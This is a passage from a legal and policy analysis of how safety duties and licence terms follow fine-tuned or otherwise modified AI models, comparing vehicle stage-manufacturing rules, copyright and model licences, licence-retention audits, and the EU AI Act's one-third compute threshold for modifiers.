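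The Code of Federal Regulations' *Vehicles Manufactured in Two or More Stages* now requires the first manufacturer to supply a document with every incomplete vehicle. The document gives the weight limits and lists the types of vehicle that the chassis can become. The manufacturer must also choose one of three kinds of statement for each applicable safety standard. The last column below shows a hypothetical version of this document for base model A.

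| Kind of statement | Example for a truck | What A's developer might write |
|---|---|---|
| The finished vehicle will comply if nobody alters certain parts | Windscreen wipers, if nobody alters their components | With its weights unchanged, A refuses requests for help with biological weapons |
| It will comply under stated conditions | Air brakes, if the axle loads stay within limits, the centre of gravity is no more than nine feet up and nobody alters the brakes | A still refuses them after fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter on up to 1 billion tokens of medical text |
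| The manufacturer cannot tell and promises nothing | A standard that depends on parts still to come | A may or may not notice dangerous drug interactions |

The first manufacturer certifies that its statements are accurate and that later companies can rely on them. Navistar's *Incomplete Vehicle Document* (2021) is marked "do not remove" at the top, because it must stay with the truck until someone certifies the finished vehicle. A company that works on the truck in between passes the document on, with a certified addendum if its work has made any of the statements wrong. The final manufacturer must make sure that the finished vehicle meets the standards. It also attaches the certification label, unless a company earlier in the chain has taken on full legal responsibility, as Armstrong's *FMVSR Interpretation* (1972) explains.

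The rule for finished vehicles is simpler. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for persons who alter certified vehicles*, anyone who alters a certified vehicle must check that it still complies and takes legal responsibility for the alterations. The alterer leaves the original label on and adds another. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for persons who do not alter certified vehicles* (2013) exempts small changes such as new mirrors, tyres or paint, as long as the stated weight ratings remain valid. According to a letter by Levin (1977), in *FMVSR Interpretation*, the labelling duty applies only to work done before the first retail sale. An AI model released as a free download has no obvious equivalent of that sale.

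Since A already works when people download it, the hospital supplier looks more like someone altering a finished vehicle, whereas a raw pretrained model is closer to a chassis. But the rules for vehicles built in stages would help the supplier more, because they require the first manufacturer to disclose what it knows. The supplier would learn which kinds of fine-tuning A's developer had tested. It would also learn that nobody had checked A on drug interactions, and would have to do that itself before certifying the whole assistant.

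### Where the truck scheme breaks down

The statement with conditions is the most valuable part of the document and the hardest to write for an AI model. A company building an ambulance can calculate where its centre of gravity is, and engineers understand why the brakes work when the centre of gravity is below nine feet. Fine-tuning has no comparable quantity. A limit on tokens or adapter size would not separate harmful training data from harmless data.

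A limit on bad data would be better, but Wang and colleagues found that the share that does harm differs between subjects, so the developer would need a separate figure for each. The supplier would also have to know how many mistakes its billion tokens of hospital records contain. A's developer could still publish the results of its own test fine-tunes, which would be useful evidence but well short of a promise the supplier could rely on.

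The statement about unaltered parts would also be hard to apply to A, because A's refusals are not a separate component. An ambulance builder can leave the wipers alone, but a full fine-tune can weaken A's refusals even if the supplier doesn't intend it. The statement would remain valid mainly for companies that use A unchanged, for example with a search tool.

A cautious developer could therefore make almost no promises. Truck manufacturers have the same option, but they must address each standard on a fixed federal list, and a customer paying for a chassis can buy from a competitor that promises more. A regulator would first have to write such a list for general-purpose models. The supplier, which got A for free, also has little power to demand better terms.

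The scheme also depends on knowing who did the work. Every truck has an identification number, and the final manufacturer certifies it under its own name. But anyone can copy A's weights and upload an uncensored version under a pseudonym, without the document. No one would certify that version, and a regulator might never find the person responsible for doing so.

Williams and colleagues also look at industries where suppliers must know their customers. EU sellers of certain chemicals that can be used in bombs, such as ammonium nitrate, must verify that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious purchases. Makers of food additives in the United States must give directions for safe use, and EU food businesses must be able to name their suppliers and customers. Williams and colleagues suggest that AI developers might vet people who want to make significant modifications, set safe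 operating limits, and have modifiers record which model they started from and what they changed.

All of this is feasible when a developer fine-tunes a model for customers on its own servers. Vetting would achieve much less with open weights, because a single approved downloader could copy A for everyone else, whereas a bag of ammonium nitrate gets used up. Safe operating limits would be as hard to set as the conditions in the truck document, and the records would depend on modifiers choosing to keep them. Often A's developer is connected to the modifiers only by the licence that came with the files.

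## What follows a work into its derivatives, in copyright and in model licences?

A licence permits something that an owner could otherwise forbid. For books, music and software, the owner's power to forbid comes from copyright, which treats changed works in almost the opposite way to customs law. Under customs law, the Japanese origin of Gibson-Thomsen's wood stopped mattering once the company had made it into brushes, whereas a novelist keeps rights over translations, stage plays and films of the novel, however much work others put into them.

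### Translations, money boxes and video games

The US Copyright Act defines a derivative work as one "based upon one or more preexisting works", such as a translation, film, abridgment or any other form in which someone recasts, transforms or adapts a work. Only the copyright owner may make a derivative work or allow someone else to. Someone who makes a derivative work owns copyright only in what they added, and gets no protection for any part of the new work that uses the original unlawfully.

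These rights accumulate. A director who films a translated novel needs permission from both the novelist and the translator. If AI models worked the same way, someone who fine-tuned an already fine-tuned model would need permission from both the base model's developer and the first fine-tuner, and someone modifying it forty generations later would still need both permissions.

A derivative work must add enough new material to qualify for its own copyright, but doing so does not free the second author from the first author's rights. In L. Batlin & Son v. Snyder (1976), Snyder had made a plastic copy of an old cast-iron Uncle Sam money box that was long out of copyright. He registered a copyright in the plastic version, and customs officials held up a competitor's imports. A federal appeals court sided with the competitor. Snyder's box was about two inches shorter and differed in small details,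 such as leaves instead of arrows in an eagle's claws, and the court found these changes too trivial for a copyright.

*Batlin* is only about what the copier owns. If the original had still been in copyright, Snyder would have needed permission whether his changes were trivial or large. A modifier therefore gains nothing by keeping its changes just below the threshold for owning a copyright, although it might gain from staying just below the European Commission's one-third threshold. Someone who quantizes A makes something like the plastic money box, so they would have no copyright of their own but would still need permission.

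Two American decisions on video games deal with changes that leave the original file alone. Galoob sold the Game Genie, a device that sat between a Nintendo cartridge and the console. It replaced individual values sent to the console, which could give a character extra lives, but did not alter the cartridge. In Lewis Galoob Toys v. Nintendo (1992), the court held that this made no derivative work, because the altered display did not incorporate Nintendo's game in a concrete or permanent form.

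The same court reached the opposite conclusion in Micro Star v. FormGen (1998). Micro Star collected 300 player-made levels for the game Duke Nukem 3D and sold them on a CD. The files contained instructions for where to place the game's artwork, but not the artwork itself. Even so, they described the new scenes in exact detail, and the court considered them unauthorised sequels to the Duke Nukem story.

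A prompt or a temperature setting is like the Game Genie, since it affects one session and leaves A as it was. A low-rank adapter in a separate file is closer to Micro Star's levels, since it is permanent, contains none of A's weights and is useless without A. However, the levels infringed because they continued a story that FormGen owned, and it is hard to say what the equivalent would be in a language model. A full fine-tune avoids this difficulty because it starts with a copy of A's weights, and copying is already the owner's right. But this only matters if A's developer has a copyright in the weights.

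### Does anyone own the weights?

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright probably doesn't protect model weights, because it protects human expression and a court could see weights as purely functional. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reaches a similar view but notes that there is no settled precedent. Courts accept copyright in source code because people write it, whereas a program computed A's 70 billion weights from the data and training settings its developer chose.

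The developer could compare weights to object code, which has copyright protection even though a compiler produces it automatically, but the comparison seems weak. Object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas training does not translate the developer's own text into weights. The developer's selection of data is a better basis for a claim, since copyright can protect an original selection. However, most pretraining data is a filtered copy of much of the public internet, and it is unclear how much of the selection would survive in the weights.

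In Europe, a developer might instead rely on the database right, which protects investment rather than creativity. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) suggests that this right could cover both a base model's weights and a fine-tuned model's, and leaves open whether the fine-tuned weights are also a derivative work. The right would help few of the developers whose models people modify most, because it is only available to makers based in the EU. That excludes Alibaba, DeepSeek and Google's American parent company. Weights may also not qualify, because the right covers collections of independent items and a single weight means nothing without the others.

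If nobody owns A's weights, the hospital supplier needs no permission to fine-tune them, and any conditions A's developer attached are much harder to enforce. But songwriters, photographers and other authors may still have rights if the weights contain copies of their work.

### Getty, GEMA and the works inside a model

Courts in London and Munich considered this within a week of each other in November 2025. In London, Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. By the trial, Getty had dropped its claim about training because there was no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that the main remaining copyright issue was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as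 a downloaded model, could be an infringing copy. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not, because its weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, 2025). It made no difference that Stability had copied images during training.

The Munich court ruled against OpenAI after GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, showed that ChatGPT would reproduce song lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models", as Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) translates it. It did not need to know in detail how memorisation works, or which parameters held a particular song. According to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court also rejected OpenAI's defence under the EU's text and data mining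 exceptions and ordered it to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany.

The same court applied this reasoning to music in July 2026, in GEMA's case against the song generator Suno. The order in LG München I (2026) prohibits Suno from storing the works in Germany as model parameters, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also loses some detail but still contains the picture or song.

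The Freelance says the GEMA ruling directly contradicts the Getty ruling. The rulings differ partly because GEMA could extract its songs from the model, whereas the English judge found that Stable Diffusion had stored none of Getty's pictures. Getty might have won if it had shown similar memorisation, because the judge accepted that a download can be an infringing copy.

Both sets of rulings could change on appeal. OpenAI's appeal is pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court and will probably focus on memorisation, according to MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*. Getty also has permission to appeal, on a point that the judge said could have "far-reaching ramifications for AI models", according to Tobitt's *Getty vs Stability AI copyright ruling UK* (2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent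 Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

Under the Munich approach, whether a modified model contains a copy of a song depends on what is in its weights now. If A has memorised a song, a fine-tuned or quantized version that still produces the lyrics also contains a copy, but a version from which further training has actually removed the song does not. The hospital supplier could therefore infringe by running its assistant on a German server, even though it has no interest in song lyrics. A's licence would not protect the supplier, because A's developer cannot license a songwriter's rights. The supplier could test for the problem as the court did, by giving the assistant simple prompts and comparing its answers with the original lyrics.

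Getty's argument on appeal would reach further. Tobitt describes it as the view that a model can be an infringing copy without containing an actual copy. If the Court of Appeal agrees, a model could infringe because of how it was made, whatever its weights now contain. That would raise the question of whether a fine-tuned version also infringes, since additional training might not remove the problem.

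American courts have mostly looked at the developer's conduct. In Bartz v. Anthropic, the court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), who recount the case in *Don't Trust the Label*, warn that applications further down the chain inherit some of the risk. Their warning goes beyond the ruling, since a company that only downloads the finished weights has neither acquired nor kept a pirated book. Taylor Wessing notes that another American decision, Kadrey v. Meta, did not analyse whether the weights were themselves copies.

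### From copyleft to model licences

Copyleft licences use copyright to keep software free. Under the GNU General Public License, first published in 1989, anyone may change a program and pass it on, but anyone who distributes a changed version must use the same licence and supply the source code, so each new user gets the same permissions and conditions. A person who breaks the conditions loses the permission and infringes copyright. A Munich court enforced the licence against a seller of network equipment in 2004, and an American appeals court held in Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008) that breaking a condition of an open-source licence can be copyright infringement.

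Responsible AI licences, or RAILs, use this mechanism to pass on restrictions on use. The OpenRAIL-M licence that came with Stable Diffusion in 2022 bans a list of uses, including harassment and giving medical advice. Google's Gemma terms and Meta's Llama licences also list prohibited uses. The table compares their wording with that of Apache 2.0, a common permissive licence.

| Licence | Derived models it covers | What the modifier must pass on | Models trained on outputs |
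|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRAIL-M (Stable Diffusion) | Modified models, works based on the model, and models made by transferring its patterns | The licence, with the use restrictions as an enforceable term | Covered if the aim is to perform similarly |
| Gemma terms (up to Gemma 3) | Nearly the same as OpenRAIL-M | The terms, with the use restrictions as an enforceable term, and notices on changed files | Covered if the aim is to perform similarly |
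| Llama 4 | "Derivative works", with no detailed definition | The agreement and a "Built with Llama" label | Allowed, but the name of a released model must begin with "Llama" |
| Apache 2.0 | Derivative works | The licence text, existing notices and a note of changed files | Not mentioned |

None of these definitions sets a minimum amount of modification. Someone who trains Gemma 3 on 817 examples has made a derivative, and so has someone who trains it with several times the compute Google originally used. Kimi K2.5, the base model for Cursor's Composer 2, has a modified MIT licence that requires the largest commercial users to display the model's name, even on products built on a derivative. This requirement applies however much training Cursor adds. Composer 2 launched without the name, but Moonshot, Kimi's developer, then stated that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership.

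OpenRAIL-M and the Gemma terms also go further than copyright on distillation. A student model trained on A's outputs contains none of A's weights, and Henderson and Lemley argue that the outputs mostly have no copyright either. The distillation clauses can therefore be enforced only as contracts, and even that is uncertain.

Suppose A came with OpenRAIL-M, and the hospital supplier left the use restrictions out of its contract with the hospital. A's developer might be able to sue the supplier for breach of contract, but it has no contract with the hospital. If the developer owned a copyright in A, it could also act against the hospital for copying the weights without a valid licence. Without the copyright, the restrictions bind only the people who accepted them. Henderson and Lemley describe a similar case in distillation, where a user posts a model's outputs online and a competitor who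 never agreed to anything trains on them. They add that some American courts will not enforce a contract that forbids copying that copyright law allows.

Even a fully enforceable licence of this kind would pass on very few safety duties. It would restrict how the supplier could use A, but would not require it to test the assistant, report incidents or compensate patients. A modifier whose model becomes misaligned by accident may have broken no term. The restrictions can also be crude. OpenRAIL-M's ban on medical advice extends to interpreting medical results, so it might rule out an assistant that drafts notes from radiology reports, however carefully the supplier tested it.

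A permissive licence has no use restrictions to pass on. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* argues that a developer cannot simply add a separate acceptable use policy to a model under Apache 2.0, because the licence grants broad, unconditional rights and lists all the conditions for redistribution. Alibaba has released many Qwen models under Apache 2.0, and someone who removes the refusals from one of them and uploads the result breaks none of Alibaba's rules.

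### How often the terms disappear

The best evidence about derived models comes from Laufer and colleagues' map of Hugging Face. They compared the licences of 320,065 linked pairs of parent and child models and found that 14.98% of the pairs, or about 48,000, had different licences. The changes tended to be from restrictive licences to permissive ones. When Gemma's licence changed, for example, it was most often to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's use restrictions or its duty to pass the terms on.

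So most modifiers keep the parent's licence label. But many parents have permissive licences, which have few conditions to drop, and the overall rate doesn't show how often modifiers keep a restrictive licence. Some of the changes are also harmless, such as one from MIT to Apache.

Far more terms seem to disappear when programmers build models into applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected licence data on 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models. They searched GitHub, the main public site for software code, for projects that used any of 9,112 popular models. In 35.5% of the links from a model to an application, a permissive licence replaced restrictive terms. When the model had a licence written for machine learning, such as OpenRAIL or Llama's, the application kept that type of licence in only 0.4% of links.

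*Don't Trust the Label* traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, and 62.3% of them included at least one item with no declared licence. In the remaining 87,639, permissive licences survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while no category with stronger obligations reached 7%. Jewitt and colleagues found that machine-learning licences survived 55.8% of the steps from dataset to model but only 4.2% of those from model to application. StarCoder, a programming model with an OpenRAIL licence, had 321 applications with a known licence, and 314 of them used a different category of licence.

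The gap between 0.4% and 4.2% probably comes from the samples. The later one includes only models that disclose their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. Both figures may also exaggerate the loss, because they come from comparing licence categories. An application can have an Apache licence for its own code and still download StarCoder from Hugging Face under StarCoder's own terms, so the programmer has not necessarily relicensed the model. But Jewitt and colleagues point out that machine-learning licences commonly require an application to include the original terms even when its own code has a different licence. Someone who looks only at the application will not learn of any ban on surveillance or medical use.

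A third audit avoids part of this problem by looking for the actual licence texts and copyright notices. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 28,724 chains in which the dataset, model and application all had permissive labels. Of the models, 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Even when a model had both the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% of the applications using it kept the notice. Copying an MIT notice takes a few seconds and doesn't restrict a company's business, so most of these omissions are probably due to neglect, not deliberate evasion.

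The same audit found that 74.2% of the GitHub applications had complete licence documents of their own, compared with 3.2% of the models. Software developers have had decades to build tools and habits for documenting licences. A similar effort might improve the figures for models, although it would do little to stop people from removing safety terms on purpose.

### Who enforces the terms?

By late 2024, Henderson and Lemley had found no model developer that had sued to enforce its terms of use, either for damages or for an injunction. Developers had only suspended some accounts, although there were suitable cases to bring. For example, Stable Diffusion's licence forbids harassment, and people had widely used the model to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The San Francisco City Attorney, rather than the models' developers, sued the operators of websites offering such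 images.

Cost may explain some of this, but Henderson and Lemley think the weak legal basis matters more. A developer that sued and lost would also show others that they could ignore its terms. Owners of ordinary software have stronger rights and do sue. Jewitt and colleagues cite a Milan decision that a company infringed copyright by selling software without meeting the conditions of an old permissive licence.

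Developers can ordinarily choose whether to enforce a licence term, but California has tried to make enforcing one such term a legal duty. Its AI Transparency Act requires developers of large generative AI systems to add hidden markers to the content their systems produce. A developer that licenses its system must require the licensee to keep this feature working. If the developer knows that a licensee has disabled it, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. Government lawyers can seek a court order against a licensee who continues to use it.

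### A duty without a threshold

If a duty follows every model based on A, as copyright follows derivative works, a modifier cannot escape it by adjusting how much training it does. Customs law and compute thresholds both leave that escape open. The duty also covers a tiny fine-tune that removes A's refusals as well as a model like Composer. This fits the experimental evidence better than a size limit does, since very small changes can be harmful.

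It would also reach many harmless models. A full set of safety duties for every derivative would burden hobbyists whose uploads hardly anyone downloads, and a modifier at the end of a long lineage might have to satisfy conditions from dozens of predecessors. Copyright eventually expires, and a new work that keeps nothing recognisable from the original is not an infringing derivative. A safety law would need its own rule for models that have kept little of A, and would have to decide whether distilled students count.

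A bigger weakness is that copyright protects the owner's interests. A patient harmed by the hospital supplier's assistant cannot normally sue over the supplier's breach of A's licence, and A's developer has little reason to sue on the patient's behalf. The developer can also drop its restrictions whenever it likes. Google did this in 2026, when it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, and DeepSeek expressly allows others to distill its R1 model. Permissive terms attract users, and the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models gives developers another commercial reason to offer them.

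A legislature could make a duty follow a model into its derivatives, as copyright does, without letting the owner waive it, by putting the duty in a statute that a regulator enforces. California's law does this for a single feature, but its method depends on the developer having a licensee and finding out what the licensee has done. Anyone can copy A's weights, so revoking a licence would not delete any copies, and somebody would first have to show that the offending model came from A.

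## When does a modifier take on a provider's duties under the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act imposes duties that a regulator can enforce, but not for every derived model. A modifier takes on these duties only by becoming a provider, meaning someone who develops an AI model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A system is the product that people use, and it contains a model along with other parts, such as a user interface. The hospital supplier changed base model A and sells a system, its note-drafting assistant, so both sets of rules could apply to it.

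### High-risk systems

The Act's heaviest duties for systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, such as software for recruitment or credit scoring. Hacker and Holweg explain that, under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system that somebody else made if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. A company also becomes the provider if it takes a system that was not high-risk and starts using it for a high-risk purpose.

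Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if the original conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) did not cover it and it either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose. As in the EU's rules for machines, much depends on what the original manufacturer planned for. If a provider has its system assessed with yearly retraining in mind, its customers can retrain it every year without becoming providers, but an unplanned fine-tune on a few hundred examples could turn a customer into a provider.

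A company can change an AI system's purpose without training the model further. In one of Hacker and Holweg's examples, a company's personnel department uses ChatGPT for a first screening of a few job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if a person checks every result. The same would happen to the hospital if it used the supplier's assistant to screen applicants for nursing jobs.

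The supplier is a provider of the assistant even without Article 25, because it developed the assistant and sells it under its own name. Its duties depend on whether the assistant is high-risk. Software that counts as a regulated medical device can be high-risk, but a tool that only drafts notes for a doctor to check may not count as a regulated device. The high-risk rules do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a recent amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

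### General-purpose models

Article 25 covers changes to high-risk systems, not to general-purpose models like A. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training A took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well above that threshold but below the 10^25 FLOP at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

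The provider of a model like A must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build the model into their products. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Only providers of systemic-risk models have to test them for safety. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

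The Act does not specify when a modifier becomes the provider of a general-purpose model. The only hints are in two of its recitals, or introductory notes. Recital 97 mentions that people may modify or fine-tune models "into new models". Under recital 109, a provider's obligations in such a case "should be limited to that modification or fine-tuning".

Hacker and Holweg point out that recital 109 could be read as referring only to the original developer. They reject this reading, partly because the original developer often doesn't know about the fine-tuning. This reading would also leave some dangerous changes uncovered. For example, if a company fine-tuned a systemic-risk model on hate speech, neither the company nor the original developer would have to assess the result.

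### The one-third threshold

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model enough to matter to authorities and to companies that build on it, so somebody should document the change. The modifier will also have used a lot of data, which may raise copyright issues. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission thinks its developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk.

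The threshold is a fraction because larger models need more compute for the same amount of training data. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens takes a tenth of the compute that A would need. Under a fixed limit, someone modifying the smaller model could use ten times as much data before reaching it. With a fraction, the number of parameters cancels out, and a full fine-tune reaches the threshold when it uses a third as many tokens as the original training.

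For model A, a third of the original compute is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is equivalent to training on 5 trillion tokens. The hospital supplier used 1 billion tokens, so it would need 5,000 times as much training to take on a provider's duties.

A modifier above the threshold has to document only its own modification, and its copyright policy and data summary cover only the data it added. If the original was a systemic-risk model, however, the Commission presumes that the modified model is one too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full duties of risk assessment, incident reporting and security.

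### When the original compute is unknown

Many developers do not publish their training compute. If a modifier doesn't know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission replaces it with the figure that defines the original model's class. The threshold becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. For A, this gives

(3.3 × 10^22) / (6 × 70 × 10^9) ≈ 79 billion tokens

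which is 63 times lower than the ordinary threshold. Suppose a company trains A on 200 billion tokens of Portuguese text. If A's developer has disclosed how many tokens it used, the company has reached only 4% of the threshold. If the developer has disclosed nothing and the company can't make an estimate, the same training puts it at two and a half times the fallback figure, and it becomes a provider.

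The fallback is normally the lowest value that the real threshold could have for a model in that class. This is cautious, but A's developer can turn modifiers into providers by keeping its own figures secret. Modifiers therefore have a strong reason to find an estimate of those figures. The Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement, so the company could probably rely on a credible outside estimate of A's training data.

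These fallback figures are similar to the Commission's first proposal for all modifiers. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, a draft from April 2025, set the threshold for general-purpose models at 10^22 FLOP and the modifier's threshold at a third of that, regardless of the original model's size. In July the Commission raised the general-purpose threshold to 10^23 FLOP and tied the modifier's threshold to the original model's compute.

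| Rule | Threshold for modifying A (FLOP) | Tokens, with full fine-tuning | Compared with the hospital supplier's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 draft | 3.3 × 10^21 | 8 billion | 8 times as much |
| July 2025, A's compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | 79 billion | 79 times as much |
| July 2025, A's compute known | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5 trillion | 5,000 times as much |

Under the draft, the supplier would have become a provider by training on its hospital records ten times instead of once. Almost no one who fine-tunes a large model becomes a provider under the final rule.

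The Commission also dropped a condition about systemic risk. Under the draft, a modifier would have had the full duties if its training pushed a model's total compute past 10^25 FLOP, provided the modifier could be expected to know how much compute the original model had used. Hacker and Holweg approved of the condition because it would have stopped companies from avoiding the systemic-risk rules by dividing the training between them.

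Without that condition, there seems to be a gap for base models trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. A modifier could start from a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and pass 10^25 by adding 1.5 × 10^24, only a sixth of the original compute. The upstream developer would never have had a systemic-risk model to assess, and the modifier would be below the one-third threshold. The Commission could still argue that the systemic risk had changed significantly, since the threshold is only indicative.

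The European Commission has promised to review its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) as technology and the market change. In May 2026, the guidelines' web page still had only the text of 18 July 2025, so legal commentary that dates the guidelines to 2026 is probably about that text.

### The open-source exemption

Developers of open models can be exempt from some of a provider's duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. If a model qualifies, its provider does not have to write technical documentation for the authorities, supply information to companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training data.

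The developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. A licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires a further licence above a certain number of users. A licence may require credit, but the one for Kimi K2.5 is hard to classify because it requires only the largest commercial users to display the model's name.

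The Commission also allows some safety restrictions, if they are proportionate and cover uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on weapons use would probably be allowed, but OpenRAIL-M's blanket ban on medical advice might not be, because it covers even careful uses.

A developer loses the exemption if it charges for the model or makes people buy support to get access. It keeps the exemption if it sells optional services alongside a free model, so Alibaba's cloud business should not disqualify Qwen. However, it is still unclear whether such a business makes a free release commercial under the new Product Liability Directive.

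The exemption makes the one-third threshold harder to apply. If A qualifies, its developer doesn't have to give the hospital supplier any documentation or include training compute in the information it must publish. Modifiers of open models are therefore especially likely to need the fallback, although the public summary of training data may help some of them estimate the compute. A modifier who crosses the threshold can also claim the exemption by releasing the modified model openly. If that model is not in the systemic-risk class, the modifier then needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the data it added.

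### Cursor's Composer models

When the Commission published the guidelines, it expected few modifications to use a third of the original model's training compute, and described the criterion as "primarily forward-looking". Within eight months, Cursor had far exceeded that threshold. If a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model, as eWeek reported, Cursor's own training used nine times the threshold. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) describes the quarter as a share of the pretraining, in which case Cursor's share of the total would be higher, because it also did a lot of reinforcement learning. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's *Composer* product page gives the company's share as 85%, which puts its compute at 17 times the threshold.

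Offering Composer 2.5 only inside its own products does not exempt Cursor from the rules. Under the guidelines, a company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU as part of a web service or an app.

The Commission also considers who controls the weights when it decides who made a modification. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Kimi's developer, Moonshot, said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a platform hosted by another company, Fireworks AI. Fireworks seems to have supplied only the platform. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor's researchers chose the base model and designed the training themselves, so Cursor looks like the modifier.

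Cursor's best defence is probably that Composer is not a general-purpose model. Cursor's researchers call Composer 2 "a specialized model designed for agentic software engineering". The April draft of the Commission's guidelines would have supported this argument, because it listed a model trained only on code among the examples of models that might fall outside the rules. The Commission left this example out of the final guidelines, which treat code as a kind of text. The remaining examples are models for narrower tasks, such as transcribing speech, playing chess or modelling the weather.

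Hacker and Holweg had criticised the draft's example. Code runs medical devices, trading systems and cars, so a model that can write code for all of them has a very wide range of uses. The defence looks even weaker for Composer, which began as a general model and can also answer questions, write plans and search the web.

If Composer 2.5 is a general-purpose model, Cursor probably has a provider's duties for its own part of the training. It might also have the duties for systemic-risk models, because the compute used to train the weights it started from counts towards Composer's total. That total passes 10^25 FLOP if Kimi K2.5's training, which makes up 15% of it, took more than 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters for each token, so Moonshot would have reached 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP after about 8 trillion tokens, roughly half of what A's developer used. Training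 on that many tokens is plausible for a leading open model.

Cursor may not remain a modifier for long. It says in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. Other companies could take its place, though. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that post-training accounted for 40% of the compute behind OpenAI's o1. A company that post-trained someone else's model in the same proportion would use two-thirds as much compute as the original training, which is twice the threshold.

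### Changes below the threshold

It is unclear who, if anyone, has to document a modification below the threshold. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, interprets the guidelines as implying that the original developer remains responsible, because it has to keep its documentation up to date throughout the model's life. But the Act does not require modifiers to tell the developer what they changed. Orrick recommends that developers require this in their contracts, along with rights to audit the modifier and recover any fines.

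Contracts could work when a customer pays to fine-tune a closed model. They are much less useful for model A, whose developer doesn't know most of the people who download it. Strict contract terms could also disqualify the developer from the open-source exemption.

Orrick's reading is doubtful for open weights. The guidelines treat later training by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle, but treat changes by others separately. More likely, nobody has to document the hospital supplier's fine-tune under the rules for models. The supplier could easily document it, because it knows exactly which records it used, but the guidelines don't require it to.

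The guidelines also do not specify whether repeated modifications add up. Orrick advises modifiers to keep a running total of their own changes in case they do. If changes by different companies are not added together, three companies in a chain could each add 30% of A's original compute, nearly doubling the total, without any of them becoming a provider. Counting earlier companies' changes, as the American aircraft rules do, would require each modifier to know what the previous ones had done.

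A modifier might also become a provider by putting its own name on a model. Hacker and Holweg would extend Article 25's branding rule to general-purpose models, so that a firm called Prompt Company would become the provider of an existing model if it offered the model as "PromptCompany-GPT". They think an invented name like "UnicornGPT" would be safe, because it doesn't draw on the company's reputation. Orrick suggests that a modifier who releases a model under its own name may become a provider regardless of how much compute the modification used. That reading would cover a huge number of small fine-tunes on Hugging Face. It is also hard to reconcile with the Act's definition, which requires a provider to have developed the model, or had it developed, and to have put its name on it.

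The most serious objection to the threshold is that it doesn't depend on what a modification does. Removing A's refusals takes almost no compute, and a small fine-tune can cause emergent misalignment. The European Commission's underlying test, a significant change in capabilities or systemic risk, could cover such cases. But the Commission says in its published answers to common questions that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. A modifier who reads this would reasonably assume that a small change doesn't bring a provider's duties.

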